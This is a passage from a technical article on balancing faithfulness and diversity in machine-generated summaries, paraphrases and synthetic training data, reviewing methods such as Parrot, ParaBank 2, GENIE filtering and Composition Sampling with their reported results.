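Copying, which the discussion so far treats as a way of cheating, is an advantage for some readers. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains a model to put passages from its source directly into its answers, after finding that responses with more copying contained fewer hallucinations. It reports that training on only 365 examples produced gains of 12.2% to 24.5% on a faithfulness benchmark. It also argues that a copied passage is its own evidence, because a reader can find it in the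 source.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people rate answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from lists of source excerpts, through quotations and paraphrases, to free text. From the excerpts to the free text, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, while the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. Readers took up to three times as long to check some of the free-text answers as they did to check quotations. A paraphrase that kept all of a quotation's content took over 40% longer to check than the quotation.

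They therefore recommend excerpts or quotations for lawyers searching legal documents and for clinicians reading patient histories. This seems right, since these readers need the exact wording and will have to check it anyway. But the recommendation depends more on the task than on the profession. They recommend paraphrases or text that the source entails for turning a conversation with a patient into a clinical note and for explaining a medical record to the patient, which require rewording. For summaries of retrieved documents, *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found a possible compromise in extracting the relevant passages first and then writing from them. Faithfulness scores were nearly as high as with pure extraction, and the summaries matched the reference answers better.

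Copying can also mislead. In one example from Worledge and colleagues, a system answered a question about property rights in India by accurately quoting a web page, but the quoted sentence came from an exam question that asked which of several statements were correct. Such cases were rare. In their sample, three of 1,383 citations attached to quotations failed to support the answer, compared with 23 of 998 for freely worded text meant to stay within its sources.

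The other objection to strict faithfulness is that a true addition, such as the correct year in the London mayoral story, can improve a summary, but the curve still counts it as an error. Worledge and colleagues give a similar case from question answering. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, a system limited to quotations described the role without naming the actress, while a freer system added her name, Elaine Stritch. The example is weaker than it looks because the name was in the retrieved text, so a checker with all of that text could have accepted it.

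Whether news summaries should include details missing from the source article depends on how often those details are true. They rarely were in the 2020 XSum study, so accepting them unchecked would have been a mistake. Current models store much more factual knowledge, and the details they add are probably true more often. An editor who wants background in summaries should still give the checker a second source, such as an encyclopedia or the newspaper's archive, and accept only details that the article or the second source supports.

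## Paraphrases and synthetic training data: filtering by meaning, ranking by wording

A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of its source but change the wording, whereas some readers of a summary want the wording copied. A paraphrasing system therefore needs two scores, one for how well a candidate preserves the meaning and one for how much its wording differs. The easiest way to raise one score is to lower the other, so the result depends on how the system combines them.

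Many paraphrasers are built to produce training data for other models. Invented content in this data rarely misleads a reader, because people rarely read the individual examples, but the next model learns from the mistakes.

### Parrot

*Parrot*, an open-source paraphraser that Prithiviraj Damodaran released in 2021, produces training examples for chatbots and voice assistants. An assistant has to recognise what a request is for, such as finding a flight, and pick out details such as the departure city. Developers label a few requests by hand, and Parrot generates paraphrases of them. Each paraphrase keeps the original request's labels, which are wrong if the meaning has changed.

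Parrot works in four steps:

1. A T5 network, a sequence-to-sequence model tuned for paraphrasing, writes a pool of candidates.
2. Parrot scores each candidate for adequacy, meaning how well it preserves the sense of the input, and discards those below a threshold. The documented example sets this at 0.99.
3. It discards candidates whose fluency falls below a second threshold, 0.90 in the same example.
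4. It ranks the survivors by how much they differ from the input, using Levenshtein distance in that example, and returns up to ten.

Levenshtein distance, the standard form of edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into another. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other, then

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

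where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they differ. The distance from an empty string is the length of the other string, which fills the first row and column. For "June" and "July", the table is:

| | – | J | u | l | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| u | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| n | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell shows a distance of 2, one edit to change "n" to "l" and one to change "e" to "y". The distance between "close" and "shut" is 5, so in the museum example the wrong month is closer to the source than the correct synonym. Levenshtein distance measures only wording, so Parrot needs to filter by meaning first, using the adequacy threshold.

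*Parrot Paraphraser*, a longer guide to the software, has an example of an error that threshold must catch. A user asks for a list of round trip flights between Indianapolis and Orlando, Florida. Two paraphrases are identical except that one keeps both cities and the other replaces Indianapolis with Chicago. Counted in whole words, the correct paraphrase is 7 edits from the request and the wrong one is 8. If both passed the adequacy check, the ranking would put the wrong one first.

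In the guide's sample outputs, some changes of meaning get through at the default settings. For a question about how good the new MacBook Pros with M1 chips are, one paraphrase leaves out the chips and another changes the question to what the chips are for. By contrast, the last paraphrase of a request for restaurants only corrects a spelling mistake. The ranking also doesn't account for how much the paraphrases differ from each other, so two neighbouring suggestions about places to visit in Russia differ only in their first word, "recommend" or "list".

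Damodaran tested Parrot's paraphrases on six datasets of labelled requests and found that four to seven original requests per intent, plus their paraphrases, were enough to train a good classifier. The test compared training with and without paraphrases, so it does not show how much the thresholds contributed.

### Checking wording before meaning

Lee (2021), in *Paraphrasing via Ranking Many Candidates*, used the opposite order. Lee's system builds its pool with M2M100, a translation model that covers 100 languages. Some candidates come from "translating" the sentence into its own language, and others from translating it into another language and back. The system then narrows the pool:

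- It removes duplicates and keeps the half that differ most from the source, up to five candidates. The measure is Levenshtein distance counted in words.
- Of those, it keeps the more fluent half, up to three, as judged by how predictable a language model finds them.
- It returns the candidate with the highest BERTScore, the word-matching measure behind BS-Fact.

Only half of the five candidates, two or three at most, reach the meaning check. The check has no minimum score, so the system returns the best candidate even if all of them have changed the meaning.

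The six museum candidates from the first table of this article show how much the order can matter. Suppose they are all equally fluent, so that only meaning and wording count:

| Order | Left after the first step | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of at least 0.9, then most distant | The three supported sentences | "Roof work will shut the museum from Monday until June." |
| Most distant half, then most faithful | The leak, the £2 million price and the storm | "A leaking roof will shut the museum from Monday until June." |

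Checking the wording first removes every supported sentence, so the meaning check can then yield only the least bad of the unsupported ones. The order matters because which candidates fall in "the most distant half" depends on the others in the pool. Two fixed thresholds would leave the same candidates in either order.

Lee's order takes less computation, since edit distance needs almost none, whereas BERTScore needs a neural network. It is also reasonably safe if nearly all the candidates are faithful, which may be true of translations of short questions. It would be a poor choice for a pool like the XSum summaries, where most candidates contain invented content.

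Lee tested the system on questions from Quora and on medical questions. The meaning score is BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity between the output and a human paraphrase. The difference score is 100 minus the output's word overlap with the source. UPSA is an earlier method that edits the sentence a little at a time.

| Output | Meaning, Quora | Difference, Quora | Meaning, medical | Difference, medical |
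|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPSA | −0.73 | 65.7 | −1.35 | 89.4 |
| M2M100 without selection | 0.04 | 43.5 | −0.56 | 35.7 |
| Lee's system | 0.08 | 69.4 | −0.51 | 68.7 |
| The source, unchanged | 0.12 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |
| Human paraphrase | 1.00 | 72.0 | 1.00 | 88.6 |

An unchanged copy of the source gets a better meaning score than Lee's system on Quora and nearly the same score on the medical questions, so the meaning score alone can't show whether a system paraphrases well. Lee's system looks good when wording is scored too, because it changes the wording almost as much as people do on Quora and loses little meaning according to the meaning score.

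Lee sensibly graded the paraphrases with different measures from those used to select them. But nobody rated them by hand, and an automatic similarity score could easily miss a swapped city or month.

The paraphrases also worked as training data, raising a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.3% to 96.3% on financial news, from 64.9% to 68.3% on English hate speech and from 52.8% to 55.0% on Korean hate speech. Unselected M2M100 paraphrases helped less, and slightly lowered accuracy on financial news. These figures are averages over five training runs, but the financial test set has only 227 sentences, so the one-point gain there is about two sentences. For a network without BERT's earlier training, Lee's paraphrases lowered accuracy on Korean hate speech from 52.3% to 51.0%.

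### Clustering the candidates

Neither Parrot nor Lee's system checks whether the candidates differ from each other. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2019) did check this when they built ParaBank 2, a collection of nearly 100 million English paraphrase pairs described in *Large-scale, Diverse, Paraphrastic Bitexts via Sampling and Clustering*. They took English sentences with Czech translations and used a model to translate the Czech back into English many times.

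For each sentence, they drew five random sets of words from the English original. For each set, they sampled 30 translations while discouraging the model from using those words, choosing every token from the ten most probable. This gave 150 candidates. A second model, which translated from English to Czech, then scored each candidate by how probable it made the Czech sentence. This helps catch omissions, because a candidate that leaves something out makes the full Czech sentence less probable.

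Hu and colleagues added the negative log probabilities from the two models and discarded candidates with a total above 3.5. They grouped the rest into eight clusters by edit distance, with one cluster centred on the original English sentence. They discarded that cluster to remove near-copies, took the best-scoring candidate from each of the other seven, and kept the top five.

People rated from 0 to 100 how well the paraphrases of 376 sentences preserved the meaning. Difference from the original is again 100 minus word overlap. ParaNMT and the first ParaBank are earlier collections built from the same Czech and English sentences.

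| Paraphrases | Meaning | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| ParaBank, better-rated version | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| ParaBank 2, ranked first | 84.4 | 75.8 |
| ParaBank 2, ranked fifth | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| ParaBank 2, best of five by human rating | 91.2 | 76.7 |
| ParaBank 2, worst of five by human rating | 72.5 | 79.3 |

ParaBank 2 changed the wording much more than the earlier collections did, while losing little meaning. Its paraphrases also differed more from each other, with difference scores of 64 to 71 between pairs of its first, third and fifth paraphrases, compared with 21 between two versions from the original ParaBank.

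The last two rows are the most relevant to selection. Choosing the best of the five by human rating would have raised the meaning score by almost seven points over the first-ranked paraphrase, with no loss of variety. Some of that gain comes from using the same ratings to choose the paraphrases and to grade them. Still, the first-ranked paraphrase scored only 0.3 points above the median of the five, so the probability score was a poor way to separate good paraphrases from bad ones. A better checker could probably have raised the meaning score without making the paraphrases more alike.

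More varied paraphrases did not make better training data in this test. Hu and colleagues trained a simple model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its correlation with human judgements was 76.5 (out of 100) when it was trained on the first-ranked paraphrases and 75.9 when it was trained on the fifth-ranked, both close to the 76.0 for the first ParaBank.

Choosing a paraphraser can mean giving up some correctness for more diversity. In *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection*, Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2024) needed paraphrases for a collection of hallucinated and correct sentences. Pegasus, an older paraphraser, was correct 94.4% of the time and scored 3.8 for diversity, while GPT-3 was correct 88.2% of the time and scored 7.7. They chose GPT-3, which seems risky for data meant to teach a model to detect errors, unless a later filter removes the incorrect paraphrases.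 T5 did worse than either model on both measures, so the trade-off only applies among reasonably good generators.

### Genie: training examples from documents

The same kind of filter can clean training data that a model writes from documents. Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *GENIE*, gave the language model Falcon-40B a passage and four worked examples, and had it write either a question with a long answer or a summary. The model wrote only one example per passage, using greedy decoding, so when an example failed the filter, there was no other candidate to replace it and the passage dropped out of the data.

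Genie applies three filters. The first removes examples with missing parts or an unsuitable length, such as a summary more than a quarter as long as its document. The second, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, checks whether the passage supports the example. The third, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, removes examples that score below 0.5.

Annotators assessed 100 question-and-answer examples from before filtering and 100 from after. The share with faithful answers rose from 53% to 76%, and the share with relevant questions from 67% to 92%. Overall quality rose from 3.48 to 4.58 out of 5. Annotators said that the errors in the remaining unfaithful answers were often subtle and that some of the additions were true.

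Yehudai and colleagues do not report how many examples they discarded, but their percentages imply at least about 30%, give or take the sampling error of 100 examples. Filtering cannot create faithful answers, so if a share s of the examples survives, the faithful survivors (0.76 × s) cannot exceed the 0.53 that were faithful before filtering, and s is at most 0.70. A faithful answer was about 2.8 times as likely to pass the filters as an unfaithful one, by the odds calculation in the first section.

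Using cleaner Wikipedia passages from an existing question-answering collection also helped, with 88% of answers faithful. Newer pipelines may also produce more faithful text to begin with, leaving much less for a filter to remove. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a factuality rate of 94.4% for synthetic text written from source documents, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 98.6%.

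The diversity results are mixed. Yehudai and colleagues measured vocabulary diversity and concluded that every synthetic collection was more diverse than its human counterpart. That holds for direct counterparts. For example, their synthetic version of ELI5, a set of answers from Reddit, scored 71.8, while the original scored 70.9. But the collection they built from freshly crawled Wikipedia pages scored 54.3, lower than either of the human question-answering sets. They did not measure diversity before filtering, so we can't tell whether the filters raised or lowered it.

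The Flan-xl model was then trained on different collections and tested on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers written by crowdworkers. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the human answers, and entailment is the share of support a classifier finds.

| Training data | ROUGE-L | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Flan-xl's own | 10.5 | 88.7 |
| ELI5, human answers | 18.7 | 33.5 |
| ASQA, human answers | 31.4 | 55.7 |
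| Genie, clean Wikipedia passages | 28.2 | 75.5 |

The model trained on Genie's data wrote answers nearly as close to the human ones as the model trained on ASQA did, and its answers were much better supported by the source. The untrained model scored highest for entailment because its answers were short and mostly copied.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the comparison was between synthetic and human data. Measuring that effect would require a model trained on the unfiltered synthetic data. The entailment scores are also weaker evidence because Genie's own filter used the same classifier that was used to score the models. A second measure, the share of an answer's words that occur in the source, rose too, but it rewards copying. The advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which scored 76.2 on entailment after training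 on Genie's data and 73.1 after training on ASQA.

### Learning from unfaithful candidates

Unfaithful candidates that a filter would discard can be useful in training if they are labelled as unfaithful. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied which ones to use when training models to summarise hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. After ordinary training, a second stage moved the models' internal representations of faithful summaries closer together and away from those of unfaithful ones.

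The faithful candidates were the human reference and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. The other 60 were versions of the reference with swapped names and numbers or with phrases that another model had filled in. Only four candidates fitted into the graphics processor's memory at once, so Adams and colleagues had to choose two faithful and two unfaithful ones from the 66. They compared several ways of choosing. The table shows the gain in an automatic faithfulness score, in standard deviations:

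| Choice of candidates | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Least lexically diverse | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Most lexically diverse | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

A "hard" set contains the faithful summaries to which the model assigns the lowest probability and the unfaithful ones to which it assigns the highest. An "easy" set is the reverse. Hard sets had the best average, which makes sense because they correct mistakes the model would make. However, they came first only on chemistry, and random sets did better on the biomedical papers.

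Diversity had a more consistent effect. The least diverse sets, measured by Self-BLEU, beat the most diverse ones on all three collections. This may be because unfaithful versions that resemble each other tend to have few alterations, so the model has to learn that a single wrong number makes a summary unfaithful. Adams and colleagues also found that the most useful unfaithful examples copied heavily from the source. Such examples are the hardest for automatic checkers to detect, so training on them may teach a generator to avoid errors that filtering would miss.

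Chemists then marked errors in summaries of 25 papers. The model trained on hard sets made 1.90 errors per summary, compared with 3.24 before the second stage. Its average relevance rank among three systems worsened from 2.04 to 2.12, where 1 is best. A change of 0.08 in rank on 25 papers is weak evidence for the trade-off Adams and colleagues see between faithfulness and relevance, though their automatic scores do support it.

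### Does filtering narrow the data?

Recent filters discard many candidates. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) had a model write questions and answers about German statutes, and a reviewer that saw only the statute text cut the 31,777 pairs to 23,905 (a 25% loss). *RARE* (2026) generated ten paraphrased questions for each of 4,800 items and required each question to pass five checks. Only 2,418 items (50.4%) had at least one question that passed. Most questions were clear and answerable, but many changed what was being asked or gave away part of the answer.

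Discarding half the data makes the rest less varied if the filter rejects some kinds of example more than others. *FaithLens* (2025), which trains a model to detect unfaithful text, found a risk that filtering for correct labels and good explanations would leave data concentrated on certain tasks and types of hallucination. It therefore groups similar pairs of documents and claims into clusters and keeps examples from different clusters. The German law project dealt with variety earlier, by asking for questions at four levels of difficulty. This is sensible because a reviewer that only discards examples cannot add a missing type of question.

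Direct measurements of diversity before and after a faithfulness filter are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from how well models perform after training:

- In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), leaving out the filter lowered accuracy on questions about images from 73.0 to 72.2 on one test and from 63.3 to 58.8 on another.
- *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) cites a comparison in which filtering programs with automatically written tests brought no improvement.
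- *SPARQ* (2025) found that filtering maths problems for quality helped on familiar kinds of problem, while filtering for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones. Selecting for both worked best at nearly every size of training set.

Only the SPARQ comparison separates quality from diversity, and it concerns maths problems rather than faithfulness to a source. Still, its result suggests that a narrow filter can look harmless when the test resembles the training data, because such a test does not reveal the lost variety.

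Keeping every accepted candidate doesn't preserve variety well either. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had a small model write eight solutions to each maths problem and trained it on those that passed a check. Keeping only the first accepted solution per problem worked better than keeping all of them. Easy problems have more accepted solutions, so keeping every solution gives those problems too much weight, and many of the extra solutions are redundant.

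There is also evidence that filtering can favor varied text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) applied a standard procedure for cleaning training data to synthetic social media comments. Comments from several models, prompted to address different aspects of a topic, survived better than less varied synthetic sets. But that procedure filtered for general suitability for training, and a faithfulness checker that gives copied wording higher scores could have the opposite effect.

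### Repeated rounds of filtering

The risk grows when a model trains on its own filtered output and then generates the next round of data. Without a filter, repeated rounds can badly degrade the model, a problem known as model collapse. But according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), choosing data by quality alone often speeds up the loss of variety.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, are more optimistic about filters, at least for the first few rounds. They analysed the simplest case, in which a model estimates the slope of a line, generates points from its estimate, discards those that a verifier rejects as implausible and fits the line again. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the estimate towards the slope the verifier assumes.

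Suppose the true slope is 2, the first estimate is 1.5 and the verifier's belief is centred on 2.2. Over successive rounds, the estimate improves as it rises from 1.5 to 2, then worsens as it continues to 2.2. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate ends up at the verifier's belief however strict the filter is. Strictness affects only how quickly it gets there. When they trained an image generator on handwritten digits and a small language model on XSum, they again found early gains that levelled off or reversed.

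The corresponding bias in a faithfulness checker is toward copied text. In the first section's example, a checker that passed 95% of near-copies but only 65% of free rewrites raised the share of near-copies among faithful candidates from 50% to 59%. If a generator learned to reproduce that mixture and the same checker filtered its output again, the odds of a near-copy would grow by a factor of 95/65, or about 1.46, each time. After five rounds, 87% of the faithful candidates that passed would be near-copies, even with the checker's threshold unchanged. Mixing human-written examples into every round would slow this drift. Yi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that fresh real data stabilises repeated training.

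## Composition Sampling: varying the plan of a summary

Most of the filters described so far work on finished text, so discarding a candidate also discards any variety it contained. Composition Sampling makes its random choices earlier, in a short plan, and can delete unsupported details from the plan before the generator writes the summary. In *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*, Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022) tested the method with and without these deletions and had people rate the summaries for faithfulness and diversity, which gives an unusually direct measure of how much diversity pruning removes.

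### From a plan to a summary

A plan here is an ordered list of the names, dates and numbers (the "entities") that a summary will mention. The generator, FROST, comes from Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*. They took PEGASUS, a Transformer already trained to summarise, and put a list of entities in front of every reference in the training data. The network learned to write the list first and then a summary to match. If d is the article, c the plan and s the summary, then

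P(c, s | d) = P(c | d) × P(s | c, d)

Composition Sampling treats the two factors differently:

1. It draws a plan from P(c | d) by nucleus sampling, with p = 0.95.
2. In the constrained version, it deletes every entity, or part of an entity, that does not occur in the article.
3. It uses beam search, with a width of eight, to find the most probable summary for that plan.
4. It draws a new plan for each further candidate.

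The randomness affects what the summary covers, while beam search keeps unlikely words out of the sentences. When Narayan and colleagues used nucleus sampling for the text itself, one summary called the footballer Santi Cazorla "Santi Cazor halibut".

They argue that sampling a plan is also safer because the network is more certain about plans than about whole summaries. For one reference, the log loss was 46.95 for the plan and 121.18 for the summary written without a plan. Most of that gap is due to length, since their other figures imply that the plan had about 40 tokens and the summary 82. The loss per token was roughly 1.2 for the plan and 1.5 for the summary. The plan made a larger difference to the entities in the summary, where it reduced the loss per token from 1.36 to 0.24. This corresponds to raising the typical probability of each correct token from 0.26 to 0.79.

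Pruning hallucinations from plans can also reduce the number of distinct candidates. Suppose the sampler draws two plans for the museum article, "Monday, June" and "Monday, £2 million, June". Without pruning, they lead to two different summaries, one with an invented price. Pruning deletes the price, which makes the plans identical, so beam search writes the same summary for both.

### What pruning costs on XSum

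The human evaluation used 50 XSum articles whose reference summaries mention at least one entity missing from the article, which makes them harder than average. Raters scored faithfulness from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 4 (entirely faithful). They also compared two of the five summaries of each article and scored their diversity from 1 (identical) to 4 (diverse).

| Method | Faithfulness | Diversity | Distinct summaries out of 5 | Self-BLEU |
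|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, PEGASUS (no plan) | 2.00 | 3.11 | 5.0 | 26.22 |
| Nucleus sampling, FROST (plan and text) | 2.11 | 3.08 | 5.0 | 31.08 |
| Composition Sampling | 2.37 | 2.73 | 4.7 | 58.94 |
| Composition Sampling, pruned plans | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 76.87 |
| Beam search, FROST | 2.63 | – | – | – |
| Beam search, FROST, pruned plan | 2.78 | – | – | – |

Pruning raised faithfulness by 0.38 points and lowered diversity by 0.48. The previous step, which used beam search instead of nucleus sampling to write the text, raised faithfulness by 0.26 and lowered diversity by 0.35, so the two steps lost a similar amount of diversity per point of faithfulness gained. Both changes were statistically significant.

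Sampling the plan lowered faithfulness from 2.63 to 2.37 without pruning, but only from 2.78 to 2.75 with pruning. The last two rows therefore show that nearly all the harm from sampling plans came from entities that pruning could remove.

Some of the rise in Self-BLEU, where higher means less diverse, comes from exact duplicates. An average of 3.5 distinct summaries out of five means that between 15% and 38% of pairs were identical, depending on how the duplicates were spread across articles. The distinct summaries also became more alike, since Self-BLEU without the identical pairs would still be between 63 and 73, compared with 56 to 58 for the unpruned version.

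However, some of the lost diversity was worthless because it came from invented details. One article reported that the football club Walsall had signed a player identified only as "Leahy". His first name is Luke, but the five unpruned plans contained five different wrong ones: Rory, Liam, Wade, Todd and Greg. Pruning removed all five names, which left four distinct summaries, two of which gained the correct detail that he had joined on a free transfer. The people who rated diversity did not see the articles, so they could not exclude invented differences. The drop from 2.73 to 2.25 therefore probably overstates the loss of useful variety.

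Pruning also leaves many errors in place. A score of 2.75 is still below 3, which means "somewhat faithful". One reason is that nothing forces the summary to follow its plan. In the earlier FROST study, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of a summary's entities that occurred in the article. For articles like these, pruning the plan raised that share from 36% to 75%, which left a quarter of the entities without a match. They also combined pruning with training FROST only on the 31% of XSum examples where every entity in the reference summary occurs in the article. On a five-point scale, people rated faithfulness at 3.31 for the original model, 3.53 with pruning and 3.85 with the combination. Only the combination was significantly better than the original.

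The other reason is that a list of entities does not specify how they are related. For an article about the politician Nick Clegg's kitchen, one sampled plan included "David Cameron" and the garbled name "Lib Demaceae", which pruning cut to "Lib". In the resulting summary, Cameron had invited cameras into the Lib Dem leader's country kitchen, whereas in the article he had invited them into his own home. Every name in the summary was legitimate, so a check on names could not catch the mistake, and the finished text would still need a faithfulness check.

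Whether pruning helps a later selection step is less clear. Narayan and colleagues also generated questions about Wikipedia passages and scored them by their overlap with a human-written question. Pruning raised the average score from 17.16 to 18.77, but the best-of-five score fell from 27.04 to 26.60. Pruning would therefore help a system that returns one candidate at random, while a system with a very good selector might do slightly better without it. On Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, pruning slightly raised both the average and the best-of-five ROUGE-L scores.

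### Why CNN/DM summaries lost less

On 50 CNN/DM articles chosen in the same way, pruning raised faithfulness from 3.45 to 3.89, above the 3.74 for ordinary beam search with FROST. The number of distinct summaries fell only from 5.0 to 4.9, and Self-BLEU rose from 58.60 to 62.81, an increase of about 4 points compared with 18 on XSum. Narayan and colleagues did not collect human diversity ratings here because they had not yet worked out how to compare summaries several sentences long.

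Pruning probably reduces diversity less on CNN/DM mainly because its plans are longer. Reference summaries contain an average of 7.55 entities on CNN/DM and 2.81 on XSum. If pruning deletes one entity from a three-entity plan, another plan can easily match the remaining two. If it deletes one from an eight-entity plan, another plan is a duplicate only if it contains the same seven entities in the same order.

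The training data matters too. About 30% of CNN/DM references mention an entity missing from the article, compared with 69% of XSum references, so FROST learns to put fewer unsupported entities into its CNN/DM plans. The ROUGE-L scores on the full test sets are consistent with this explanation. Pruning raised ROUGE-L slightly on CNN/DM, from 38.69 to 39.28, and lowered it on XSum, from 36.98 to 35.89, where matching the reference often requires a detail that isn't in the article.

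### Scoring faithfulness and diversity together

Self-BLEU compares only wording, so Narayan and colleagues introduced a measure of content called Self-Entailment. It is the average probability, according to an entailment classifier, that one candidate entails another. Two paraphrases entail each other and score high, even if they share few words. Their combined measure, EDNA (for "Evaluating Diversity aNd fAithfulness"), is the harmonic mean of the two qualities:

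EDNA = 2 × E × (1 − S) / (E + 1 − S)

E is the average probability that the article entails a candidate, and S is Self-Entailment. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so the score is near zero both for five copies of one faithful sentence and for five varied sentences that the article doesn't support.

The published averages for E and S do not reproduce the published EDNA scores:

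| Method | E | S | EDNA computed from averages | EDNA reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: focus sampling | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| XSum: nucleus sampling, PEGASUS | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| XSum: Composition Sampling | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| XSum: Composition Sampling, pruned | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| CNN/DM: nucleus sampling, PEGASUS | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| CNN/DM: Composition Sampling | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
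| CNN/DM: Composition Sampling, pruned | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Narayan and colleagues probably computed EDNA for each article and then averaged the results, although they do not describe this step. This would explain why every reported score is lower than the one computed from the average E and S, since averaging by article can never give the higher result. For example, if one article gets E = 0.9 and S = 0.9, and another gets E = 0.1 and S = 0.1, EDNA is 0.18 for each, so the average is 0.18. Averaging E and S first gives 0.5 for both, and an EDNA of 0.5.

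Averaging by article is the better choice, because a reader with five copies of one summary gains nothing from the variety in another article's summaries. It also reduces the lead of pruned plans over unpruned ones on XSum, from 0.09 when EDNA is computed from the averages to 0.05 in the reported scores. The two versions of EDNA differ most for focus sampling and pruned plans, the two methods that produced the most duplicates.

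EDNA has weaknesses as a guide to choosing a method. Nucleus sampling and unpruned Composition Sampling had the same EDNA score on XSum, and nucleus sampling scored higher on CNN/DM, although human raters found Composition Sampling significantly more faithful on both. Invented differences between summaries also raise the score, since "Rory Leahy" and "Liam Leahy" do not entail each other. EDNA mostly measures faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.48 with human faithfulness ratings and only 0.17 with human diversity ratings.

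### How closely diversity and faithfulness are linked

Narayan and colleagues also compared each automatic measure with the human ratings. Lexical diversity (one minus Self-BLEU) had a rank correlation of 0.88 with rated diversity and −0.21 with rated faithfulness. The second correlation is surprisingly weak for a supposed trade-off. Based on the square of the correlation, lexical diversity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in faithfulness ranks. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more diverse of two sets of summaries would be less faithful about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

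Yet among the four sampling methods in the XSum table, each gain in average faithfulness came with a loss of diversity. This is compatible with the weak correlation between diversity and faithfulness, because some articles are much harder to summarise than others, and those differences can hide the effect of changing the method. Low diversity also does not guarantee accuracy, because a generator can repeat the same mistake five times. The weak correlation shows that a pool's diversity is a poor guide to its faithfulness, but not that a method can increase diversity without reducing faithfulness. It remains possible that some methods could improve one without giving up much of the other.

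### Combining the two aims at each token

Other researchers have tried to get both qualities while the generator chooses tokens, without a separate plan. Three of these methods describe their goal in nearly the same words, but they measured different things:

| Method | Measure of faithfulness | Measure of diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Focus sampling (2021) | Entailment by the article | Difference between candidates |
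| IFDID (2022) | Overlap with the reference; presence of the input words | Distinct word pairs across all outputs |
| Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search (2023) | Question-answering score; human votes | Lack of repetition within one output |

Focus sampling is the method closest to Composition Sampling. In *Focus Attention* (2021), Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues trained a summariser to estimate which tokens suit an article's topic. For each candidate summary, their method uses that estimate to sample 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, then adds common words such as "the". It sets the probability of every other token to zero and uses beam search to generate the summary from the remaining tokens.

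With the PEGASUS version of their model, the average entailment score on XSum was 33.6 for focus sampling, 23.2 for nucleus sampling and 44.8 for ordinary beam search. But ten focus samples contained only 2.77 distinct summaries on average. In Narayan and colleagues' later test, focus sampling had the lowest average ratings of all the sampling methods for both faithfulness (1.88) and diversity (1.84). Its summaries of the Leahy article began with "Welsall" and misspelled his old club, Falkirk, as "Falkock". The random vocabulary probably lacked the tokens needed to spell the names, since restricting the vocabulary can exclude correct words as well as unsupported ones.

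IFDID, short for Information Filter upon Diversity-Improved Decoding, comes from Meng, He and colleagues (2022), in *IFDID*. It first adjusts the probabilities of selected tokens, favouring those related to the input and penalising repetition. It then keeps only tokens whose information content is close to the entropy H of the distribution:

|−log q(y) − H| ≤ ε

Here q(y) is the token's probability and ε is a threshold. The filter is based on the idea that people tend to choose words that are neither too predictable nor too surprising, which has little to do with the source. Suppose a generator gives "June" a probability of 0.5, "July" 0.3 and "spring" 0.2. The entropy is 1.03, and the three tokens carry 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 units of information. With ε = 0.2, which Meng and colleagues used for stories, the filter keeps only "July", even if the article clearly states June.

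IFDID was tested on writing sentences from a set of concepts, stories from keywords, and advertisements from clothing specifications. On the stories, distinct word pairs made up 26% of IFDID's output, compared with 16% for nucleus sampling. An advertisement counted as faithful if it contained all the input words, so it could add a silk lining that wasn't in the specification and still get the best score. Even by this standard, raters scored IFDID at 2.51 on a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst, behind beam search at 1.94 and nucleus sampling at 2.15. The results may be useful for creative writing, but they are not evidence that IFDID reduces hallucination.

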